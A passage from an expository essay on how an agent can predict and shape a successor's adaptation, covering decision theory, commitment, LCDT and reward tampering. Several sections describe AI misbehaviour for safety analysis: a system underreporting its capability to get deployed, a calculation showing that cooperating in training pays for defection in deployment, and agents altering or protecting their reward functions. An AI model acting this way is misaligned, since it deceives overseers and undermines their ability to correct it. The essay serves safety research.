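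- The action is the best one given those beliefs, counting the value of anything the agent expects to learn from it.
- What the agent observes after taking the action doesn't change those beliefs.

In one example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect. They would discover their mistake only if they skipped the ritual, and their beliefs give them no reason to skip it.

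Other mistakes produce evidence that leads the agent to correct them. A colonial governor who wants fewer cobras offers a bounty for dead ones, and people start breeding cobras. In Halpern and colleagues' version, the governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5 when he offers it. He can't explain the extra snakes with his model, so he adopts a better one and withdraws the bounty.

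A false belief can also keep an agent's behaviour from settling. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action it keeps taking eventually looks like the worse one, so it switches between them forever. Halpern and colleagues show that this can't happen if nothing is random and the agent's initial set of possible models includes the true one.

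The sunrise problem could easily arise in a version of the corridor with no ice and a separate supply of parcels in each square. Suppose the robot believes that the right-hand square has a parcel 60% of the time and the left-hand one 30%. It always goes right and finds a parcel 60% of the time. If the designer now raises the left-hand figure to 90% without telling the robot, it sees nothing unexpected and keeps going right. A mechanised graph should still have an arrow from the left-hand supply to the robot's rule, because a robot that knew about the change would go left. But the fixed-policy prediction is correct for this robot. Ice would help, because the robot would sometimes slide left and discover the change.

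Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete and places some value on being surprised. It tries actions with uncertain consequences mainly when the familiar ones give poor results. Such a robot might eventually look on the left, though probably not while it treated 60% as good enough.

A successor may also be mistaken about its predecessor. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example in which a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. The human can see the system's capability and wants to deploy it only if its report is true. But the system believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities, and that the human sees only the report and will deploy only a system with low capability.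 The system gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 otherwise.

In the real game, honest reporting is an equilibrium. In the game that the system believes it is playing, always reporting low capability is one. What we would expect is that a highly capable system hides its capability and the human rejects it, which isn't an equilibrium of either game. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore work upwards from the deepest layer of belief:

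1. The system thinks the human expects an honest report. So it predicts that the human will deploy it if the report is "low".
2. Its best response is to report "low" whatever its capability.
3. The human knows that the system reasons this way and can see its true capability. So the human deploys it only if "low" is true.

The system expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average. To make this prediction, the predecessor has to know what its successor believes about the predecessor's beliefs, and where that chain of beliefs stops. Both may be hard to find out for a trained system.

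### The Vingean principle

A predecessor that knows its successor's goal, options and beliefs could in principle compute the successor's best response, but, as with Deep Blue, it usually can't in practice if the successor is more capable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) draws on a *Vingean principle* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in 2013. The principle requires a theory of trust between agents to allow for a predecessor that can't predict what its successor will do.

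Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when it had the chance. They ask when an agent would trust its own later self in this sense. Their agent follows *updateless decision theory*, which chooses the action for each observation o using the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E[u | π*(o) = a]

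Here π* is the agent's policy and u is its utility.

This version of the theory, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time, which can cause trouble. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is likely enough to be red, it will press red too. The payoffs have the same two-to-one ratio as in the matching game, so it should press green only if it thinks the chance that it chooses green the other time is above 1/3.

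A later version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. But they find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, so it has no separate later self to trust. That is also an unrealistic way to build a powerful agent.

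### A successor that its predecessor would leave alone

Their main result, Theorem 3, is about UDT 1.0. A *policy-point* is a pair (o, a), meaning that the agent responds to observation o with action a. A self-modifying action forces the policy to include a particular policy-point. The theorem has five assumptions, given here with "now" and "later" for the two choices, though the formal version doesn't mention time:

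- *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modifying action changes one policy-point, which belongs to a different observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, given that the later self would take that action anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* Suppose the agent knows only that its later self will take whichever action belongs to the best pair of present and later actions. It values this at least as highly as it values the best pair itself.
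- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair. This excludes cases like the two buttons.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action that will produce.

The conclusion is that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof starts with the value of an arbitrary self-modification and replaces it with something at least as good at each step:

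| Expected utility of | Compared with the row above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing a particular later action | | |
| Only pretending to, if the later self would take that action anyway | equal | fine-grained fairness |
| The best pair of present and later actions, with no self-modification now | at least as high | it is the maximum |
| The best present action, if the later self takes whatever belongs to the best pair | at least as high | faith in joint argmax |
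| The best present action, if the later self follows UDT 1.0 | equal | action coordination |
| The best present action, with nothing assumed about the later self | equal | knowledge of the decision procedure |

The last row is the value of not self-modifying, so self-modifying can't be better. The agent never needs to know what its later self will do.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of faith, which rules out doubt about the later self's calculation. Suppose an agent knows that forcing its later self to steer right would succeed 70% of the time and forcing it to steer left 30%. If it thinks the later self's calculation will pick the wrong direction one time in ten, leaving the choice open is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Forcing "right" is worth 0.7, so the agent would rather do that.

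Demski and colleagues say that this is "like knowing how good your next move in chess will be" before knowing which move it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also note that the proof needs an agent that can assign probabilities to the results of its own probability calculations, which is hard to do consistently. They call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe" and expect to be able to relax them only partly, because a learning agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time. They present all their results as preliminary sketches.

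A further problem for predicting adaptation is that the modifications force particular responses and, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge, can't depend on the current policy. A modification can be "steer right in an empty corridor", but not "do the opposite of what you would have done" or "keep training from your present rule". In a mechanised graph, forcing a response means setting part of the successor's decision rule directly, so that this part stops responding to anything else. Moving the parcel or changing the scoring instead changes another mechanism and leaves the successor to find its own response. Theorem 3 gives a predecessor a reason not to override a successor that shares its goals, beliefs and way of choosing. It doesn't help predict what that successor will do when its surroundings change, and it doesn't cover a successor with different goals.

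### Predicting without the exact rule

A predecessor that can't work out its successor's rule can still bound the outcome over all the rules that seem plausible. In the icy corridor, the robot ends up on the right between 25% and 75% of the time whatever rule it follows, so for the designer who wants it near the charging point, moving the parcel is worth between 0.45 and 0.95. That range is wide, but other quantities have much tighter bounds. With the parcel at q = 0.49, the robot succeeds between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time under any rule, so a designer who cares only about deliveries doesn't need to predict its direction.

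The predecessor can narrow the range by assuming that the successor is nearly optimal, with a rule within some margin ε of the best. In the corridor, steering the wrong way lowers the chance of success by |(2p − 1)(2q − 1)|, so the robot can steer the wrong way with a probability of at most

ε / |(2p − 1)(2q − 1)|

or 1 if this is larger than 1. With p = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, the results are:

| Chance the parcel is on the right (q) | Cost of steering the wrong way | Highest chance of steering the wrong way | Chance of ending on the right |
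|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 12.5% | 25% to 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 25% | 25% to 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 50% | 25% to 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 100% | 25% to 75% |

Near-optimality always limits how badly the successor does at its own goal, but it limits the effect on other people's goals only when a wrong choice would lower the successor's own performance by much more than ε.

This approach can work for a very capable successor, because the predecessor doesn't need to find the best rule. If the successor's rule is within ε of the best, it performs at most ε worse than any rule the predecessor can think of. When the two share a goal, this bound may be all the predecessor needs to know. But the bound doesn't determine which equilibrium two successors will reach, since allowing a margin of error can only add possible equilibria.

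In some cases, the predecessor can use simulation to find out which decision rule the successors will adopt. It makes the change in a copy of the environment, lets copies of the successors learn there and records what they do. Unlike the other two methods, simulation includes how the successors actually learn, along with their habits and mistaken beliefs. It is also compatible with the Vingean principle, because the predecessor only has to run the successors, not out-think them.

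The copies have to start from the same point as the successors they are meant to predict. In the matching game, successors that already go left together will probably stay there after the payoff falls, while new ones trained from scratch may well settle on the right. One run isn't enough, because even if twenty independent runs all end with both going left, the chance of a different result next time could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A successor that can tell a simulation from reality may also behave differently in each, as evolution strategies did in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.

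## Choosing an action when the successor will respond to it

A predecessor that can predict its successor's response still has to decide how to use the prediction. For the designer who wants the robot near its charging point, moving the parcel to the left shelf would be worth 0.95 if the robot did not adapt, but is worth 0.45 once it does. Leaving the parcel on the right is worth 0.75, so a designer who decides only once should leave it there. The choice is harder for a designer who decides afresh on every trial or can make a binding promise. There are also reasons to build an agent that deliberately ignores such responses.

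### Plans that a later self won't follow

Economists first studied this problem within a single person. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and is free to revise the plan later. At time τ the person maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility it brings at that moment, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. As the present moves forward, the weights move with it, so a plan that was best on Monday may no longer be best on Tuesday.

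Suppose someone has 120 units of food for three days, gives today a weight of 1 and each of the next two days a weight of ½, and has utility equal to the logarithm of consumption. The best plan divides the food in proportion to the weights, into 60, 30 and 30. The next morning, 60 units are left, but the second day now has a weight of 1 and the third still has ½. The person would now rather eat 40 and leave 20, instead of the planned 30 and 30, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that the original plan generally stays optimal only if the weights shrink at a constant rate, so that the weight on a day t days away is λ(t) = kᵗ.

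Someone who doesn't notice the problem, whom Strotz calls a spendthrift, keeps making plans and abandoning them. Someone who does notice can precommit, for instance by locking away 30 units until the third day. If that isn't possible, they can choose the best plan that their later self will carry out.

Economists now use *naive choice* for planning as if one's later self will comply, and *sophisticated choice* for planning around what that self will actually do. Sophistication alone changes nothing in the food example, because a person who foresees the 40–20 split still does best to eat 60 on the first day. Only precommitment secures 60, 30 and 30. In the corridor example, sophistication changes the decision. The naive designer moves the parcel, expecting 0.95 but getting 0.45, while the sophisticated designer leaves it and gets 0.75. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and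 Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which the two methods produce the same plan and the person never revises it.

### Intervening on an action or on a rule

If the designer chooses a square once, before the robot trains, that choice is an ordinary cause of the robot's rule. Applying the do-operator to the choice gives the right answer, provided the robot's rule can adapt to it in the model.

Now suppose the designer chooses a square, A, separately for each parcel. The robot can't see where the parcel is when it chooses its direction, D, but over many trials it has learned how the designer usually decides. The designer's decision rule affects the robot's direction through the arrow Ã → D̃, but where the designer puts today's parcel has no effect on which way the robot steers today.

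MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this difference to compare three theories of rational choice. Their graphs include probabilities for the agent's own action and rule, which an influence diagram leaves blank. With W for the designer's payoff and obs for whatever the designer has observed, the theories choose the option with the highest value of:

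- E[W | do(A = a), obs] in *causal decision theory*
- E[W | A = a, obs] in *evidential decision theory*
- E[W | do(Ã = ã)] in *functional decision theory*

The causal formula intervenes on the action. This cuts the arrow from the designer's rule to the action, so the action carries no information about the rule or the robot. The evidential formula conditions on the action, so learning that A is "left" is evidence about the designer's rule, and therefore about what the robot has learned. The functional formula intervenes on the rule itself and accounts for all of the rule's effects, including the robot's response.

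| Calculation | Right | Left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, if the designer expects the robot to steer right | 0.75 | 0.95 | left |
| Causal, if the designer expects the robot to steer left | 0.25 | 0.45 | left |
| Evidential, if the designer is unsure of its own rule | 0.75 | 0.45 | right |
| Functional | 0.75 | 0.45 | right |

On the causal calculation, left is better by 0.2 whatever the robot does, so the designer puts every parcel on the left. The robot learns this, and the designer gets 0.45 per trial. On the functional calculation, the designer compares the rules "always right" and "always left" and chooses "always right". The evidential row assumes that the designer thinks it follows one of these two rules but doesn't know which. If it already knew its rule, it would learn nothing more about the robot from its action, and the advantage of choosing right would disappear.

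MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the theories with *Newcomb's problem*. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The predictor responds to the agent's rule much as the robot responds to the designer's. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice cannot change what is already in them. The other two theories recommend taking only the opaque box.

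The evidential and functional theories recommend different actions when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor supplies the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Once the agent has seen the boxes' contents, its action is no longer evidence about them, so evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that agents who follow this recommendation win $11,000 on average, whereas an agent that could bind itself in advance to leaving the $1,000 would average $990,010. To do as well without binding itself, an agent has to choose a rule instead of an action and also stop conditioning on what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination *updatelessness*.

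An updateless agent that sees the million turns down another $1,000 it could pick up, which looks perverse at that moment. Defenders of its rule reply that agents who follow it nearly always find the million and other agents almost never do. I think a predecessor can set much of this dispute aside when it chooses its rule before the successor learns that rule, because the rule is then an ordinary cause of the successor's behaviour.

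The harder case is a successor that is a copy of its predecessor. Suppose the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can see that the other runs the same source code. Altering one agent's compiled program would not change the other's behaviour, so an agent that intervenes on its own rule in this physical sense still betrays its twin. An agent using functional decision theory instead considers what would happen if the source code compiled differently everywhere. That would change both agents, so it stays silent. MacDermott and colleagues call this notion of causation *logical*. They acknowledge that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of such an intervention from experiments.

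A predecessor can often manage without functional decision theory. *Updateless causal decision theory* uses the same formula, E[W | do(Ã = ã)], with ordinary physical causes, and an experimenter can estimate this value by randomly assigning rules to similar agents. Updateless evidential decision theory conditions on the rule instead, using E[W | Ã = ã]. MacDermott and colleagues think the evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory.

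They also recommend drawing the arrow to a prediction from the agent's decision rule, not from its action. If the prediction depended on the action, and the agent saw the prediction before acting, the graph would contain a loop and the agent could make every prediction false by doing the opposite.

### Payoffs that only the rule can reach

Suppose now that the two shelves cost the same. The designer cares only about where the robot ends up, and the robot cares only about finding the parcel. Where the designer puts a particular parcel affects the robot's payoff but not the designer's own. The only route from the designer to its payoff is

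Ã → D̃ → D → X → W

One agent in the example by Kenton and colleagues is in the same position, but under their assumptions it can't use the route. A designer that uses the route keeps the parcels on the right and gets 0.75 per trial. A designer that doesn't use the route has no reason to prefer either square, and gets 0.25 per trial if it happens to favour the left.

If the designer takes the robot's rule as given, every rule the designer could follow gives it the same payoff. Kenton and colleagues break ties between equally good rules with a fixed order of preference, so the designer follows the same rule however its payoff changes. Because the designer's rule doesn't respond to anything, Algorithm 2 labels both the designer's choice and the designer's payoff as chance variables. Someone who trusted these labels would wrongly conclude that the robot was the only agent in the corridor.

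An agent that chose by intervening on its own rule would use the route, which would break the best-response assumption. Leave-one-out discovery could still fail to detect this, because a designer who knows that the experimenter is holding the robot's rule fixed gains nothing by acting strategically.

### Commitment

With the cheaper shelf back in the example, a designer who adopts the rule "always right" will be tempted to break it. Once the robot has learned to steer right, each parcel that the designer slips onto the left-hand shelf earns an extra 0.2. A commitment removes the temptation. Mishra and colleagues represent it as an intervention that fixes the decision rule of one agent, the *leader*, before another agent, the *follower*, chooses its own. They use a game with these payoffs, the leader's first:

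| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T earns the leader 1 more than B whatever the follower does. Without a commitment, the follower therefore expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better by committing to an action that looks worse, or to a mixture:

| Leader's commitment | Follower's best response | Leader gets | Follower gets |
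|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | R | 3 | 2 |
| T half the time | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T two-thirds of the time | L or R | 3.67 if the follower plays R | 0.67 |

Committing to B helps both agents. The mixtures give the leader more at the follower's expense, up to the point where the follower is indifferent. The leader gets 3.67 only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, but a leader who plays T 66% of the time gets 3.66 without relying on that.

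The follower has to know about the commitment. If the leader secretly binds itself to B, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1, which is worse than making no commitment. (Mishra and colleagues' text gives 2 for this case, but their payoff for B and L is 1.)

The corridor has the same structure, with "left" in the place of T. A designer who commits to putting every parcel on the right raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.75. A mixture is better still, since the robot will keep steering right as long as more than half of the parcels are there. Putting 49% of them on the left gives the designer 0.75 + 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.848. But the robot would then lose only one percentage point by steering left, so a slight error in its estimate could make it do so. Putting 40% on the left gives the designer 0.83, and the robot would lose ten points by steering left. That larger margin seems worth the 0.018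 reduction in payoff.

A drawback of commitment is that the leader can no longer adapt either, because fixing its rule removes every arrow into it. If the right-hand shelf collapsed, a designer who was truly bound would keep trying to use it.

### Ignoring the response on purpose

*Lonely causal decision theory* (LCDT) deliberately leaves out the successor's response. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed it in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), a forum post about deceptive AI. They worry about a system that behaves well in training only because of how its overseers will react, and behaves differently later. They doubt that people could recognise every deception by a much more capable system, so they look for a broader property that rules deception out. An LCDT agent believes it can't affect anyone else's decisions, so it has no reason to deceive them.

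An LCDT agent chooses as follows:

1. It takes a causal model in which labels show which nodes are agents' decisions, including its own later ones.
2. On every path from its present decision to another decision, it cuts the last arrow, the one that enters the other decision.
3. It gives each of those decisions a fixed distribution, by averaging over what it expected itself to do before it started choosing.
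4. It picks the best action in the altered model, as causal decision theory would.

The cuts apply only while the agent is choosing. It can still learn from an accurate model in which its actions do influence others.

Suppose an LCDT designer makes a single decision about the parcel before the robot trains, and had expected to leave it on the right. In the altered model, the robot steers right whatever the designer does, so moving the parcel is worth 0.95 and leaving it is worth 0.75. The designer moves it but receives only 0.45. If the designer had expected to move the parcel, it would have compared 0.45 for moving it with 0.25 for leaving it. It would still have moved the parcel, but it would have forecast its payoff correctly.

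This is the naive designer's mistake, but Shimi and Hubinger want agents to make it when the alternative is manipulation. In the simplest version of one of their test problems, an agent faces a training stage and then a deployment stage, and can't tell which one it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run. Cooperating in training earns nothing but lets the agent continue to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0. An agent that defects with probability x at each stage earns

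x + (1 − x) · 4x

on average. This is highest at x = 5/8, where it comes to about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. So it pays to behave well some of the time in training for the sake of defecting later. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does in training will affect the overseer. It is therefore indifferent there, prefers to defect in deployment, and always defects. Its developers see this in training and can correct it.

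### What LCDT needs and what it costs

LCDT depends on which parts of a model are labelled as agents. If a model describes a person as a mass of neurons, none of which is an agent, LCDT cuts no links and the agent is free to deceive that person. Likewise, in the corridor example, a designer whose model treats the robot's training as an ordinary physical process will foresee the change of direction, leave the parcel alone and get 0.75. Shimi and Hubinger suggest that a system might learn to label agents by imitating people, who tend to see too many agents rather than too few. But the labels can depend on which variables the modeller includes, as in the thermometer example.

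An LCDT agent also can't ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking will make a difference. Shimi and Hubinger accept this loss because they see the main use of such agents as simulating other systems, in particular HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that person, who can consult further copies. An agent that only has to match HCH's answer doesn't need to influence anyone.

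Readers of the post questioned whether the altered model makes sense. Joe Collman imagined an agent considering burning someone's kite. The agent can predict that the kite will be destroyed but has to keep its old forecast of what the person will do, so it may be almost certain that the kite is gone and fairly confident that the person is still flying it. Nearly every action changes somebody's later options a little, so Collman argued that an LCDT agent with consistent beliefs would have to think it influenced nothing at all. Hubinger accepted the inconsistency because he thought it arose only at the moment of choice and did no harm in a task like imitating HCH. Another commenter pointed out that the model will still produce a score for burning the kite, perhaps by representing the person as miming kite-flying, but that the score may be worthless.

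An agent can also leave a person's decision unchanged but alter its effect. If it swaps the wires behind two buttons, the person presses the same button as before and gets the other result. Shimi replied that this wouldn't be deception, because the agent would have no reason to hide the wires. The objector agreed but noted that it would have no reason to reveal them either. If developers trained away every swap they noticed, the unnoticed ones would remain.

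An LCDT agent might delete itself to free some disk space, since it assumes that its later self will act the same way regardless. Hubinger answered that it would do this in training, where people could see and correct it. LCDT is meant to make an agent's faults visible, not to remove them. It is still difficult to find an agent worth correcting, because an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm caused through other agents in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere.

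A commenter objected that LCDT would permit trickery, such as a football-playing agent shooting where the goalkeeper least expects. The example does not support the objection, because the goalkeeper has to move before seeing the shot. The shot therefore has no causal path to the goalkeeper's decision, and LCDT has no arrow to cut. The commenter conceded this and said the example would need repeated shots from which the goalkeeper could learn.

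Hubinger was more worried that simulating HCH efficiently may require an agent to run components that are themselves agents. The agent would then misjudge the effect of any adjustment to those components while doing the task its proposers most want it for.

### Later selves with changed rewards

LCDT cuts an agent off from everybody's later decisions. A more limited form of the same idea applies only to the agent's own later selves, when someone may change what they are rewarded for. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, start from an agent that could interfere with its own reward function. One remedy is to have it judge the future by the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

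R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₖ is the reward function at step k. The agent then gains nothing by installing an easier reward function for later, because it won't use that function to judge its present plans.

The agent must still assume something about what its later self will do if the reward function changes. An agent that *considers* the change, like the sophisticated chooser, predicts that its later self will pursue the new reward. An agent that *ignores* the change, like the naive chooser, plans as if it controlled all later actions and would keep pursuing the present reward. Here the naive agent may be safer.

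Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare them in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
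| Considers the change | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Ignores the change | neither avoids the user nor alters the tiles, and collects diamonds |

The last two differ if, for example, the shorter route leads past the user and leaves time to collect five rocks, while a detour leaves time for four. The agent that considers the change knows that its later self will stop collecting rocks after meeting the user, so it values the short route at 0 and takes the detour. The agent that ignores the change values the short route at 5, takes it, meets the user and switches to diamonds. The user gets what they wanted, but the agent has made a bad mistake by its original standard.

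The claim that an agent of the considering kind will only want to preserve its reward function rests on three assumptions: the reward function does not affect the world directly, carries no information about how the world works, and is not itself something the agent is rewarded for. Each could fail. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or provoke a correction because the user's reaction would reveal something useful. The first and third assumptions are enough to ensure that an agent of the ignoring kind has no interest in influencing its reward function.

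Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't recommend one kind of agent for every purpose. The considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while the ignoring agent lets people change it. But the ignoring agent can waste effort because it can't prepare for the change. It may spend a morning moving rocks into place and an afternoon clearing them away to make room for diamonds.

They describe another design that can, in which the agent treats what the user wants as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, if the agent knows that the corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But it may disregard a correction that it judges uninformative, and it will judge badly if its designers gave it the wrong assumptions about how corrections relate to what people want. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore suggest combining the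 two designs, so that the agent plans for corrections to its reward function but ignores the possibility that people will change the way it learns from them. People can then replace the learning process if it goes wrong, and the agent has no reason to stop them.
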